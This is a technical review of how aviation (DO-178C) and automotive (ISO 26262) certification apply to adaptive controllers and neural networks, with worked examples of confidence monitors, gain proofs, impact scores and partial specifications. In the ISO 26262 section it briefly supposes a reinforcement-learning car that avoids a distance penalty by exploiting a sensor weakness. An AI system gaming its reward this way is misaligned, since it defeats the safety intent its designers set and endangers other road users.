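### Confidence measures in flight

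NASA's Confidence Tool, an example of the monitoring that Jacklin proposes, calculates during flight how reliable the neural network's current output is. Researchers first developed its statistical model for pre-trained networks and later extended it to networks that learn in flight. The method is Bayesian, which broadly means it uses a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value.

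For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, estimated from the data so far as 2.0 ± 0.1. An input of 1 gives an output of 2.0 ± 0.1, while an input of 5 gives 10.0 ± 0.5. A monitor with an uncertainty limit of ±0.3 would accept the first output and flag the second. Confidence rises as more data narrow the range of plausible weights, so the measure also helps engineers judge whether learning has settled.

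Jacklin says the tool determines whether an output is reliable, but does not specify a threshold or a response to a low score. Much of the tool's safety value would depend on those choices. A monitor that only warns the pilot leaves the faulty output in use, while one that disconnects the network needs another controller ready to take over.

High confidence in the network's output does not prove that the output is correct. If an airspeed sensor always read 10 per cent high, its data would be consistent, and the weights could settle within a narrow range around the wrong values. Nor does high confidence show that the whole aircraft is stable. To assess stability, Jacklin points to a different tool that NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center developed for the X-38 crew return vehicle. The tool moved the elevator and rudder slightly at chosen frequencies, measured the response and calculated stability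 margins in flight. The results agreed well with the simulation.

Low confidence is also difficult to act on. The network has little data on flight with severe damage, so its confidence is likely to drop just when the aircraft most needs an adaptive controller. Disconnecting the network then is safe only if the backup can fly the damaged aircraft, and if developers could show that in advance, they would have much less reason to install the network.

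## DO-178C objectives judged for systems that learn in flight

Two later studies of learning systems went into more detail than Jacklin's 25 topics. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues surveyed adaptive control and artificial intelligence algorithms for civil aircraft, sorted them by approach and identified the gaps in certifying each one. They worked for NASA at the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the research firm SIFT. They observe that civil certification assumes an applicant can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. A learning controller only partly fits this assumption, because its developers can specify the learning algorithm in advance but not the values it will learn in flight.

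*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) works through the objectives of DO-178C for a single flight controller. The FAA sponsored the study, but it does not represent FAA policy. NASA's Langley Research Center first surveyed adaptive systems, and Honeywell then analysed the objectives. The three Honeywell authors, Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj (2013), had already published a methodology for NASA and listed the research still needed to implement it.

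### The example controller

Wilkinson and colleagues at Honeywell define an adaptive system as one with active feedback, meaning that it measures its performance, adjusts its own parameters and measures again. This definition excludes gain scheduling. Adaptive systems are still so varied that the team considered a general assessment infeasible and chose one type to analyse.

The example is an onboard flight controller that compares the aircraft's response with a model of the expected response and calculates updated parameters. The new values take effect only after a trigger, which can be a pilot's command, a failure, or a signal from a health management system that monitors components such as sensors and hydraulics. Two safety requirements were set at the outset. The parameters must stay within ranges that guarantee stability and controllability, and the control error must shrink to approximately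 zero.

They chose adaptive control partly because it had a long research history and several military applications, including a guided bomb. They also wanted a system that a computer model could represent accurately enough for automated analysis. This requirement ruled out self-modifying code and genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions through random changes and selection. It also favoured the remedy they later proposed, which relies on such models.

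### Why testing is not enough

Each learned parameter is a real number, so even a narrow range contains infinitely many values. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that nobody can show by review, test or conventional analysis that the controller meets all its requirements at every value.

Taken literally, this argument would also apply to conventional software. A 32-bit parameter has about 4.3 billion possible values, far too many to test, but conventional software also reads quantities such as airspeed that nobody tests exhaustively. Testers instead divide the values into equivalence classes, groups that the software should treat alike. For the fuel warning described earlier, every reading below 500 kg should have the same effect, so a few readings on each side of 500 kg can stand for the rest. The difficulty with a learning controller is that nobody knows how to divide its learned values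 into such classes.

The second argument is that the expected result of a test depends on what the system has already learned. Suppose a controller multiplies the pitch error by a gain, which starts at 1.5, and then adds a tenth of the error to the gain. After three errors of 1 degree, the gain is 1.8. After errors of 1, −1 and 0 degrees, it is back at 1.5. If the next error is 2 degrees, the controller commands a correction of 3.6 degrees in the first case and 3.0 in the second. Both are correct results of the algorithm, so a tester who doesn't know the earlier errors cannot tell whether 3.6 is right.

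In a laboratory, engineers can usually read the controller's memory or load a chosen gain before the test, so Wilkinson and colleagues go too far, for that setting, in describing the learned state as unobservable and therefore unknown. In their notes on the objectives, they call the example controller deterministic once its starting conditions, including the learned values, are fully defined. A tester who loads a gain of 1.8 can therefore expect 3.6 degrees. But this test shows only that the software multiplies correctly. Software testing cannot show whether 1.8 is a safe gain for the aircraft in its present condition, because that depends on the aircraft.

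### Constraints, models and proofs

For this reason, Wilkinson and colleagues rely mainly on system requirements. DO-178C assumes that the requirements it starts from are correct and complete. They recommend that an applicant first build a safety case, then derive system requirements and design constraints from it, and only then apply DO-178C to show that the software implements them. ARP-4754A and ARP-4761, the industry guidelines for developing aircraft systems and assessing their safety, cover the first two steps.

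The requirements should be mathematical, so that engineers can verify them by formal proof or by analysing a model. An invented controller shows how a proof can cover values that nobody will test. Let x be the deviation from the commanded pitch and k the learned gain. In each computing cycle, the controller applies a correction of k times x, and each unit of correction removes 0.8 units of deviation. The deviation in the next cycle is:

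x_next = (1 − 0.8k)x

If designers restrict the gain k to values between 0.5 and 2.0, the factor in brackets lies between −0.6 and 0.6. Each cycle therefore removes at least 40 per cent of the deviation, whichever gain in that range the controller has learned, even if the gain changes from one cycle to the next. At a gain of 2.5, the factor would be −1 and the aircraft would swing back and forth indefinitely, and at higher gains the swings would grow.

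A continuous-time stability proof like Jacklin's would show no such upper limit for this controller. The example therefore supports Wilkinson and colleagues' advice to model a digital system in discrete time.

The proof also depends on the figure of 0.8, which describes the aircraft. If the aircraft flew faster and its control surfaces became more powerful, the figure might rise to 1.4. A gain of 2.0 would then give a factor of −1.8, and the deviation would grow by 80 per cent in each cycle even though the gain was still within its permitted range. Real controllers are harder to analyse because their variables affect one another. Such a controller can be stable at every fixed setting and still become unstable as learning moves it between settings.

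Constraints on the parameters are therefore only part of the proposal. Wilkinson and colleagues set five system safety objectives, which an applicant would meet alongside those in DO-178C:

1. During development, engineers ensure that the learning algorithm is stable and converges, using proofs and validated assumptions.
2. In flight, monitors check that stability and convergence still hold. Range limiters restrict the inputs and learned values, and recovery logic responds if a monitor detects a failure or a broken assumption.
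3. The adaptive algorithm controls the aircraft only when appropriate. The health management system or a confidence measure can engage and disengage it.
4. Engaging or disengaging it does not jolt the aircraft. A fader blends the old commands into the new ones, and the algorithm can learn in the background before it takes control.
5. The algorithm does not adapt to noise or drift away from a good solution. A dead band stops it from learning when the signals are too small to be informative.

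The fifth objective deals with the sensor-noise problem Jacklin described. For the first objective, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest L1 adaptive control, a design method that separates the speed of learning from robustness. In many adaptive designs, faster learning makes the controller less stable while it adapts. They say L1 control guarantees stability and allows learning as fast as the hardware permits, which would address Jacklin's complaint that a stability proof does not guarantee the speed of convergence. NASA had used L1 control for research on an unmanned scale model of a commercial aircraft.

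Such guarantees hold only under stated assumptions. Wilkinson and colleagues say an applicant might have to define assumptions such as linear aircraft dynamics and continuous-time operation. A badly damaged aircraft may not behave linearly, and a digital computer works in discrete steps. The second objective addresses this by requiring monitors to detect broken assumptions, but the system then needs a backup to switch to. In the first phase of the study, the NASA team warned that a controller that adjusts its own gains directly may have no workable backup, in which case its safety might depend entirely on analysis completed before flight.

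The trigger in the third objective is also open to dispute. The FAA study's example relies on either an automatic or a manual switch to the adaptive controller. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, considers the automatic switch impossible to certify and expects that pilots would never use the manual one. He suggests letting an untrusted controller operate inside limits enforced by a certified one, which takes over when the aircraft reaches them. This works for an undamaged aircraft, but he acknowledges that the switchover problem returns for a damaged one, because engineers would have to remove the limits.

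Rushby and the FAA study also differ on how much certification would have to change. In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) wrote that systems that modify their functions in operation require an overhaul of the basic framework. Wilkinson and colleagues cite his work to support checks during flight, but they expect no major change to the regulations. They would keep the existing objectives and ask regulators to accept more analysis, simulation and proof as evidence.

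### The verdicts in Appendix C

With the five safety objectives defined, the Honeywell team followed four steps:

1. List the DO-178B and DO-178C objectives that are difficult to meet for the example controller.
2. Work out what each objective is for and why it is harder to meet than for a non-adaptive system.
3. List the controller's own functional and safety objectives at system level.
4. List the methods that could supply the evidence.

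Appendix C of the study contains the results and lists the intent of each objective, taken mainly from DO-248C, the companion volume of explanations. This let the team compare a proposed substitute with an objective's purpose as well as its wording.

The verdicts are comparative, as Jacklin's were. Each entry explains why an objective is harder for the example controller or notes that it may be no harder. Objectives with similar difficulties share an entry, and the table below lists the hardest groups. The label A-7.5, for example, means the fifth objective in table A-7 of DO-178C.

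| Objectives | Why they are harder | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance and traceability of requirements and code (including A-3.1, A-3.6, A-4.1, A-4.6, A-5.1 and A-5.5) | Reviewers cannot easily confirm that the requirements capture everything the controller may learn, or that nothing unintended remains | Formal methods showing that system safety properties survive each step from requirements to code |
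| Verifiability (A-3.4, A-4.4, A-4.11, A-5.3) | Testers may be unable to check every learned configuration | A planned mix of tests, analysis and simulation |
| Compatibility with the target computer (A-3.3, A-4.3, A-4.10, A-6.5) | Learned values make worst-case memory use and running time harder to determine | Limits on computing resources, with monitors in flight |
| Compliance and robustness of object code (A-6.1 to A-6.4) | Test cases would have to cover all inputs in combination with all learned states | Test cases derived by formal methods, and simulations with randomly varied conditions |
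| Correct test procedures (A-7.1) | Expected results are hard to predict, especially while learning is still converging | Expected results calculated by formal methods |
| Test coverage of requirements (A-7.3, A-7.4) | Tests cannot readily cover all the behaviour that learning makes possible | Records that trace requirements to analysis and simulation as well as tests |
| Structural coverage (A-7.5 to A-7.7) | Coverage of the code does not measure coverage of the learned states | Proofs covering every path through the program, plus a new measure of the learned states |

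Counting the grouped entries separately gives 39 objectives that are harder for the example controller. This assumes that the reasons given for developing requirements also apply to the derived requirements and source code grouped with them. Another eight objectives may be no harder. These include partitioning, which keeps a fault in one piece of software from affecting another, and conformance to the developer's own standards for requirements, design and code. The wording is cautious, with phrases such as "possibly no more difficult". Only the production of the object code is described as "not more difficult" without qualification.

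The verdict on traceability depends on whether one judges the learning algorithm's code or the behaviour the controller learns. Wilkinson and colleagues, unlike Jacklin, judge traceability separately from design, and they mark it as harder at every level from system requirements to source code. Developers could still link each line of a learning algorithm to a requirement, which may be all that Jacklin had in mind. But those links would not show that the requirements cover every behaviour the controller could acquire, and the objective is partly meant to expose unintended functions.

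Some of the difficulties seem smaller than the entries suggest. Multiplying by a gain of 1.8 normally takes a computer as long as multiplying by 1.5, so learned values alone should have little effect on running time. Running time is a more serious concern for an algorithm that repeats a calculation until it converges, or for a network that adds neurons during operation. The NASA team had discussed such networks in the first phase, but the Honeywell example has a fixed structure.

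The evidence proposed for object code has a different weakness, because tests under table A-6 concern the object code itself, whereas an engineer may have proved a property of a model or of the source code. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the formal tools available for showing that object code meets its requirements and finishes in time on the target computer. These tools may also need to be qualified under DO-178C, which requires evidence that a tool is trustworthy enough to replace the work it automates. The researchers see no need to change the guidance on qualification, but they expect difficulty in qualifying tools that generate adaptive code or simulate all of its behaviour.

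Of the four gap-analysis verdicts, "met after adaptation" comes closest to describing most of the harder objectives, provided the proposed proofs work. Structural coverage is the main exception because the coverage report can be the same whatever gains the controller has learned, as with the runway detector's weights. Proofs about every program path would help, but Wilkinson and colleagues consider them inadequate for MC/DC.

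### Two missing techniques

According to the study, its approach needs two techniques that did not exist. The first would divide the learned states into a manageable number of equivalence classes. The second, a counterpart of structural coverage, would measure how completely engineers have verified those states.

The pitch controller's classes are easy to find. Below a gain of 1.25, the factor 1 − 0.8k is positive, so the deviation shrinks steadily towards zero. Above 1.25, the factor is negative, so the aircraft overshoots in each cycle before settling. Engineers could test one gain from each class and several near 1.25. If they tested only gains between 0.5 and 1.0, a coverage measure could show that they had tested one class out of two.

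This works because the controller has one parameter and a known formula. If a controller had 20 parameters, each divided into only two classes, there would be 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. The boundaries could also depend on several parameters at once, in which case dividing each range separately would misplace them. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest using continuity, presumably because nearby parameter values should produce similar behaviour, but they do not give a method for finding the boundaries. A coverage measure of this kind would also require the classes to be defined first.

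Without these techniques, engineers can still simulate the controller with thousands of randomly chosen gains, but they would not know whether the runs had missed a small region where it behaved differently. A proof over the whole range of gains avoids this problem for the property it covers, such as stability. It gives no assurance about properties that nobody thought to specify, which structural coverage is supposed to help expose.

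### What the verdicts leave out

The Honeywell team did not finish the analysis, which they attribute to limited resources. For some objectives, they say they could not conclude whether a learning system posed special difficulties. Appendix C gives no verdict on A-7.8, which concerns test coverage of the data and control passing between software components, or on A-7.9, which concerns code that the compiler adds. It has no entry for A-2.3, the objective of developing a software architecture.

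Appendix C also omits the tables on planning, configuration management, quality assurance and certification liaison, which hold 21 of the 71 objectives at Level A. Some of these may be no harder to meet for learning systems, but configuration management deserved attention. Two aircraft could carry identical software but learn different gains in service, so a version label would not show how each one behaves. An investigator reconstructing an incident would also need a record of the learned values.

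Nobody had tried the whole method on a real controller. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend doing so, with verification up to and including flight tests, and suggest an L1 controller as a candidate. They also leave open whether formal methods can show that a neural network is stable under all normal and abnormal inputs. They expect their recommendations to suit a wider variety of systems, but they base this on one example, chosen because it was feasible to model. Two years later, *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) still listed certification gaps among the topics to address.

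The objective-by-objective analysis also excludes systems that developers train offline and then freeze, so applying its verdicts to a frozen network requires a separate argument. The two main difficulties largely disappear for such a network, because it has one set of weights instead of a range of possible ones, and its answer to a given input does not depend on what it processed earlier in the flight. Engineers may still not know the right answer for an input, but for a different reason.

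Other difficulties remain in a changed form. The NASA team noted in the first phase that it is often difficult or impossible to work out analytically how a trained network's structure relates to the process it represents, so traceability is hard even for a frozen network. Appendix C proposes a proof that the learning algorithm converges in flight as part of the evidence for traceability, but this proof would not help with a network that has stopped learning.

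The first phase did include a frozen example, a network that Goodrich and Barron Associates trained to convert fuel sensor signals into a fuel quantity, replacing a large lookup table. The developers trained it on data from a detailed model of the fuel system, then fixed its weights. They used mathematical analysis to show that the output stayed within acceptable bounds between the points they had tested. The NASA team used this case to draw up safety considerations for fixed systems in general. The training data should represent the intended behaviour completely and correctly, and the verification data should be independent of the training data. Developers should show that learning is disabled in operation and that the network's nonlinear behaviour is safe across its entire operational input range. The runway detector's range would include every image the camera might produce in service,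 whereas a fuel gauge receives sensor signals with known limits.

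## Counting which ISO 26262 software methods apply

The aviation studies examined whether an applicant could still show the results that a standard requires. Much of Part 6 of ISO 26262 consists of tables of methods, so an analyst can also check whether each method still works on a trained model. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) of the University of Waterloo did this for the 2011 edition in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) then calculated a weighted score for the methods that check software in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*.

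### Five areas of impact

Salay and colleagues searched all ten parts of the standard for places where a trained component needs different treatment from a programmed one. They found five, in hazard analysis (Part 3) and software development (Part 6).

The first is the definition of a hazard, which ISO 26262 limits to harm from malfunctioning behaviour. A driver who trusts automated steering may stop watching the road and lose the skill to take over, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Salay and colleagues want the definition to include such cases. They see no need to change it for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. A car might learn to avoid the penalty for driving too close to others by exploiting a weakness in its sensors, so that it no longer registers the distance. The cause is a faulty reward, and the standard already covers hazards caused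 by faults.

The second area is faults. A neural network can have a fault in its layout, its learning algorithm or its training set, and developers need special tools to find these. Salay and colleagues argue that all such faults lead to the same type of failure, an incorrect output for some input, so the standard's existing failure analysis still applies. They are right about the type of failure, but it also matters which inputs cause the errors. A detector that is wrong once in 1,000 images is more dangerous if all its errors involve pedestrians at night. Salay and colleagues also warn that training sets may contain too few safety-critical cases.

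The third area is the use of a training set in place of a specification, which became one of the two main obstacles in the 2018 report. The fourth is how much of the system is trained. Bojarski and colleagues had trained a network to steer directly from raw sensor data, with no separate lane detection or path planning. Such an "end-to-end" system has no parts that engineers can develop and check separately, and retraining it on slightly different data can rearrange any internal structure it has. Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only in individual units, connected by a programmed architecture.

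The fifth area is the methods in the tables.

### Sorting the 34 unit-level methods

Salay and colleagues counted 75 methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262. Of these, 34 apply to units and 41 to the architecture and the assembled software. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only to build individual units, so they published results for the 34 unit methods, sorted into three categories.

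| Category | Closest gap-analysis verdict | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ok | Met as written | Analysis of boundary values | Testers choose inputs at the edges of a range and do not need to know how the unit works inside |
| Adapt | Met after adaptation | Walk-through | Reviewers cannot follow a network's weights as they follow code |
| N/A | Not applicable | No multiple use of variable names | A trained model has nothing that corresponds to a variable name |

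Most methods in the Ok category treat the unit as a black box. An exception is fault injection, in which testers deliberately damage the software to see how it responds. With a neural network, they can break connections or change weights at random.

None of the categories means "not satisfiable", which may be the right verdict for walk-throughs. Salay and Czarnecki wrote in 2018 that walk-throughs and inspections require an interpretable model, and they called interpretability an active research problem. "Adapt" can therefore mean either a known change or an unsolved problem, and the percentages do not distinguish the two.

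About 40 per cent of the methods were classed as N/A, whether the count covered all of them, only those with a recommendation or only the highly recommended ones. That is about 14 of the full list of 34. Ten of the 34 are rules for designing and coding a unit, such as initialising variables, limiting pointers and avoiding recursion. The 2018 report rejects these ten as a group because they are biased towards imperative programming languages, such as C, in which a program is a sequence of commands. If the 2017 classification did the same, only about four of the other 24 methods (17 per cent) would be N/A, and the 40 per cent would mostly reflect one table of coding rules.

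Developers would still have to follow those rules when writing the inference code, which has variables and loops even though the trained model has neither.

Salay and colleagues point out that the same bias makes it hard to use other mature programming styles, such as functional and logic programming. They recommend that the standard describe methods by intent and maturity. For example, reusing a variable name can confuse a reader and hide a bug, so the standard could require any accepted technique that makes an implementation clearer. Assessors would then have to decide which techniques are accepted. This would be difficult for machine learning, where most best practices have yet to achieve consensus, according to the 2018 report.

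### Why the usable methods cluster at lower ASILs

The highly recommended methods that work without change are concentrated at the lower ASILs. Salay and colleagues conclude that these methods are less relevant where safety is most critical.

However, their chart shows percentages, and the number of highly recommended methods differs between ASILs. *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018) reports that 27 of the 34 methods are highly recommended at ASIL D. If six of 12 highly recommended methods were usable at ASIL A and nine of 27 at ASIL D, the share would fall from 50 to 33 per cent even though three more methods were usable.

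Fault injection is one usable method that becomes more important as the risk rises. Rapita Systems lists it as recommended at ASILs A to C and highly recommended only at D. The clustering also nearly disappears when Salay and colleagues count recommended methods along with highly recommended ones. The standard deviation of the percentages across the four ASILs then drops from up to 13 points to 1 or 2.

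Compared with a developer at ASIL A, a developer at ASIL D will therefore need a substitute or a justification for a larger share of the methods that the standard recommends most strongly, but will not necessarily have fewer methods that work.

### Changes in the verdicts

Salay and two colleagues classified the methods themselves and did not report having anyone else repeat the classification. Henriksson and colleagues provide a partial check. They asked two automotive safety experts how to adapt the seven methods that are highly recommended at ASIL D and that Salay and colleagues had marked "Adapt". The 2018 report comments on the same methods.

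| Method | Proposal in Henriksson and colleagues | Comment in Salay and Czarnecki |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-formal notations | Use them for the training phase | Already in use, for example in layer diagrams, but not standardised |
| Inspection | Inspect the training tools and the network's design | Requires an interpretable model |
| Semi-formal verification | Apply it to the training phase | Search efficiently for inputs that produce a wrong output |
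| Static code analysis | Current tools cover it | Check properties of the trained model with a solver |
| Back-to-back comparison test | Add requirements on test cases and sensitivity | Not applicable |
| Branch coverage | Current tools cover it | Works for decision trees; deep networks need a similar measure |
| MC/DC | Current tools cover it | Works for decision trees; researchers have proposed a version for deep networks |

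The verdict on the back-to-back test changed from "Adapt" to "not applicable" within about a year, although two of the authors were the same. In this test, engineers give a design model and the finished code the same inputs and compare the outputs. The earlier verdict seems better, because developers could run the same images through the training and onboard versions of a network to look for the small discrepancies that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe.

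For inspection and static code analysis, the two experts in the report would examine the tools that produce the network, whereas Salay and Czarnecki want to examine the network itself. An inspection could find no faults in the training software and still reveal nothing about what a particular set of weights does.

Henriksson and colleagues write that existing tools support branch coverage, but also that full branch coverage of a neural network is irrelevant. These statements can both be true if the tools measure coverage of the inference code. In the runway detector example, a single image covered all of that code. Henriksson and colleagues would prefer to measure sensitivity by checking that a slight change in the input does not cause a large change in the output.

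### Lack of specification

Salay and Czarnecki traced most of these difficulties to two obstacles. The first is that developers use machine learning for some functions that nobody can completely specify. They took this argument from *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car parts supplier Bosch.

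Verification in a V-shaped process has to show that each design stage does not contradict the stage above it or add behaviour. Engineers rely on knowledge of the world to get from one stage to the next. Spanfelner and colleagues consider the physics of anti-lock brakes complete enough to yield a full technical specification. But nobody can describe all existing objects and their classes, so developers of object recognition fit a general type of function, such as a neural network, to classified samples.

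The samples are only a partial specification because they do not specify the correct output for any other input. A good fit also does not prove that the developers chose the right type of function. Spanfelner and colleagues give an example in which a straight line fits a set of points well, although the true relation is a sine wave.

This leaves a gap between the safety goal and the software requirements. For an emergency brake, the goal might be never to brake unless a collision is unavoidable. The software requirements describe a general learning program, which becomes specific to braking only when developers adjust its parameters. Reviews and unit tests can show that the program works as designed ("neurons behave like neurons", in the paper's words), but not that the brake meets its goal. In one of the paper's examples, a radar system mistakes a drinks can or a drain cover for a car, and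 the vehicle might then brake in front of following traffic.

Spanfelner and colleagues do not think a complete specification guarantees safety either. They cite a German court case about an airbag whose designers had defined an accident as a certain acceleration. When a pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag opened, apparently as the software's specification required, and the driver crashed.

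Spanfelner and colleagues propose accepting and measuring a small residual risk for functions that engineers cannot fully specify. Developers would set a maximum rate of safety-goal violations, test the system on enough real data to estimate the actual rate, and keep monitoring it after release. ISO 26262 already treats random hardware failures in a similar way, but it does not set failure rates for software.

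The paper's examples are mainly vehicles and other objects, and Salay and colleagues extended the argument to pedestrians. A developer could define a pedestrian as a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs. This leaves out anyone who is in a wheelchair, has one arm or has their head hidden from view. The developer can add each exception but cannot know when the list is complete. Salay and colleagues also cite psychological evidence that rules can only partly define the categories people use, which need examples as well.

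The argument is convincing for perception, but it concerns the function rather than its implementation. A hand-written pedestrian detector would also lack a complete specification. By contrast, the neural network that converted sensor signals into a fuel quantity replaced a lookup table, so its developers had a reference for the right answers.

### Non-interpretability

The second obstacle is that people cannot read what most trained models have learned. Salay and Czarnecki contrast neural networks with Bayesian networks, whose nodes can stand for concepts such as "temperature" or "precipitation type". Engineers cannot inspect or walk through an uninterpretable model, and they may also struggle to interpret the results of formal verification or static analysis.

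Interpretability can be useful even without a specification. Salay and Czarnecki point out that everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians, so a reviewer who could read a detector's logic would notice if the logic was wrong. The rule-based networks Kurd and Kelly proposed would allow such a review, but only for functions that experts can express as rules.

### The impact score

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much each obstacle reduces the verification and testing methods available. For each type of method, they calculated:

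S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m,a) / Σ R(m,a)

Here, a is the ASIL, and both sums run over all methods m of that type. C(m) is 1 if developers can still use the method under the condition in question and 0 otherwise. R(m,a) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that ASIL and 2 if it highly recommends it. A method with no recommendation presumably counts as 0.

Appendix A of the report lists the grades for four error-handling mechanisms. The published scores do not include these mechanisms, but they can show how the formula works. At ASIL D, static recovery and error-correcting codes are recommended, so each counts as 1. Graceful degradation, which protects the most important functions after a failure, and independent parallel redundancy are highly recommended, so each counts as 2, for a total of 6. Salay and Czarnecki consider all four usable with machine learning, so the score is 6/6 = 1.

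Redundancy depends on having different kinds of models or different training sets. If a team had only one kind of model and one training set, C would be 0 for redundancy and the score would be (1 + 2 + 0 + 1)/6 = 0.67. At ASIL C, where redundancy is only recommended, the score would be 4/5 = 0.80.

The published figures are averages over the four ASILs:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
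| No specification, interpretable model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, uninterpretable model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Salay and Czarnecki conclude that verification and testing both need a specification and that interpretability is critical for verification. The difference between the last two figures makes sense, because a tester can run a network and compare its output with the specification without understanding its weights, whereas a reviewer has to understand what they are reviewing.

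A score of 0.50 means the loss of half the total weight, although they describe it as the loss of half the methods. The weights are a choice, because ISO 26262 ranks "highly recommended" above "recommended" but does not make it worth twice as much. In the ASIL D example, the score without redundancy is 0.75 if all four mechanisms count equally and 0.63 if a highly recommended mechanism counts three times as much as a recommended one.

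The published averages may be less sensitive to the weights. Grades change from one ASIL to another, but the standard deviation across the four ASILs is never more than 0.03, so a moderate change in the weights would probably not move the averages far. Readers cannot check this because the report omits the grades for the verification and testing methods and the values of C(m).

The report also lists more methods than the 2017 paper, 83 instead of 75. Its list includes eight topics for coding guidelines, such as naming conventions and style guides. Without these, 75 methods remain, 34 of which concern units, as in the 2017 paper. Neither work gives this explanation, but all the subtotals agree with it. The difference does not affect the impact scores, since coding guidelines are neither verification nor testing methods.

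### Limits of the score

C(m) is either 0 or 1, so a method that works only in part must count as fully usable or unusable. Losing a method also doesn't always mean that a requirement can't be met. The four error-handling mechanisms are alternatives, so a team without redundancy could still use graceful degradation, which has the same grade at ASIL D.

The score also does not measure how many faults a method would find. A testing score of 0.97 means that testers can carry out nearly every kind of test on an uninterpretable model if they have a specification, not that those tests would reveal 97 per cent of what they reveal in ordinary software. The score excludes checks that Part 6 does not list, such as whether the training images include enough people in wheelchairs.

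The report scores an interpretable model without a specification and an uninterpretable model with one. Its biggest omission is a model with neither a specification nor interpretability, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians. The published figures still set limits on the scores for this case, assuming that a method usable under each condition separately is also usable under both together. Testing loses 0.48 of its weight without a specification and 0.03 without interpretability, so its combined score must be between 0.49 and 0.52. Verification loses 0.50 and 0.74. These losses add up to more than 1, so they must overlap, and the combined score can be anywhere from 0 to 0.26.

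## Rewriting the ISO 26262 software requirements for machine learning

Most of Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 report covers the requirements that the listed methods are meant to satisfy. They restate each affected requirement in Part 6, interpret it for a trained model, judge whether it applies and propose a change where it does not. They also add requirements for work Part 6 does not mention, such as collecting training data. In total, they amend three requirements and add twelve.

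They assume supervised learning, in which a model learns from inputs labelled with the right outputs. As in the 2017 paper, they allow it only in individual components. The table gives their verdicts on the main clauses, numbered as in the 2011 edition.

| Clause | Verdict | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4.7: coding guidelines on eight topics, such as low complexity and naming conventions | Generally not applicable | Prefer types of model that follow the guidelines on complexity, diagrams and naming, which help people interpret them |
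| 6.4.1: software safety requirements | Partly applicable | Write the strongest possible partial specification and a specification for the data set |
| 7.4.14–15: mechanisms for detecting and handling errors | Applicable | Limit plausibility checks and monitors to what the partial specification covers; use different models or training sets for redundancy |
| 8.4.4: design principles for units, such as avoiding recursion | Not applicable | None yet, because the field has no accepted equivalents |
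| 8.4.5: unit verification by review, proof and code analysis | Generally applicable, but heavily reliant on interpretability | Choose the most interpretable model that can do the job; check its properties with a solver |
| 9.4.3: unit testing | Generally applicable | Test against the partial specification; adapt fault injection to the model; check why each test passed or failed |
| 9.4.5: structural coverage | Not directly applicable, but the intent is achievable | Use a comparable measure for the type of model; make any added tests comply with the data set specification |

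Two of these verdicts understate the problem. Clause 8.4.4 lists its design principles as ways to achieve eight properties, including simplicity, robustness and testability. Salay and Czarnecki consider all eight relevant to machine learning. The individual principles are not applicable, but the requirement to achieve the properties still applies, and there is no accepted way to meet it, so "not satisfiable" would be more accurate.

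Clause 8.4.5 is "generally applicable" only if researchers make the model interpretable. If they don't, the verification methods retain about a quarter of their weight under the report's impact score.

### When to allow machine learning

The first new requirement, MLIN1, makes the team assess at the start of development whether a programmed component could acceptably meet the safety requirement. If so, the team must program it. The decision depends mainly on whether anyone can specify the requirement completely. Nobody can completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", so machine learning is allowed. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" calls for a programmed component, because a program can combine distance sensors such as lidar and radar to find any object in the way.

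A team can sometimes avoid machine learning by adopting a stricter requirement. For example, a car that detects every obstacle can avoid pedestrians without identifying them as people. But if the car must hit one of two obstacles, it needs to know which is a person. The stricter requirement can also cause unnecessary braking. In an example from Spanfelner and colleagues, a radar system mistook a drinks can for a car, but under the stricter requirement the can would be a genuine obstacle.

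The gate would tend to exclude the networks that are easiest to verify, such as the fuel-quantity network that replaced a lookup table, and let pedestrian detectors through. This may still be the right policy, since a table is easier to check than any network. The word "acceptably" also allows exceptions, for instance if the table does not fit in the onboard computer's memory.

### A partial specification for pedestrians

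Clause 6.4.1 requires safety requirements for every software function whose failure could violate a higher-level safety requirement. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that developers cannot satisfy it directly for functions they cannot completely specify. Their amended version accepts a partial specification, a formal constraint that every input-output pair of the learned function must satisfy. One form consists of a precondition and a postcondition. For a function F and all inputs I:

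if I satisfies the precondition, then (I, F(I)) satisfies the postcondition

A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input. A partial specification must allow at least one, and for some inputs it allows several. It has an advantage over a training set because a single constraint can cover infinitely many inputs, while a million labelled images give the right output for only a million inputs.

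Salay and Czarnecki illustrate this with a detector that answers yes or no to whether an image contains a pedestrian:

- The sufficient condition is that an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and in a standing posture, is a pedestrian.
- The necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, so anything taller is not a pedestrian.
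- The invariant is that moving the content of the image one pixel to the right does not change the answer. If g is the function that moves the content, F(g(I)) = F(I).

Here are the answers that the first two conditions allow for five objects:

| Object | Sufficient condition | Necessary condition | Permitted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult, fully visible | Met | Met | Yes |
| Lamp post, 20 feet tall | Not met | Not met | No |
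| Person in a wheelchair | Not met | Met | Yes or no |
| Litter bin, 3 feet tall | Not met | Met | Yes or no |
| Statue of a standing man, 10 feet tall | Met | Not met | None |

A detector that fails to detect anyone in a wheelchair would satisfy this specification. The invariant only requires the same answer before and after the shift, so a detector that answers "no" both times satisfies it.

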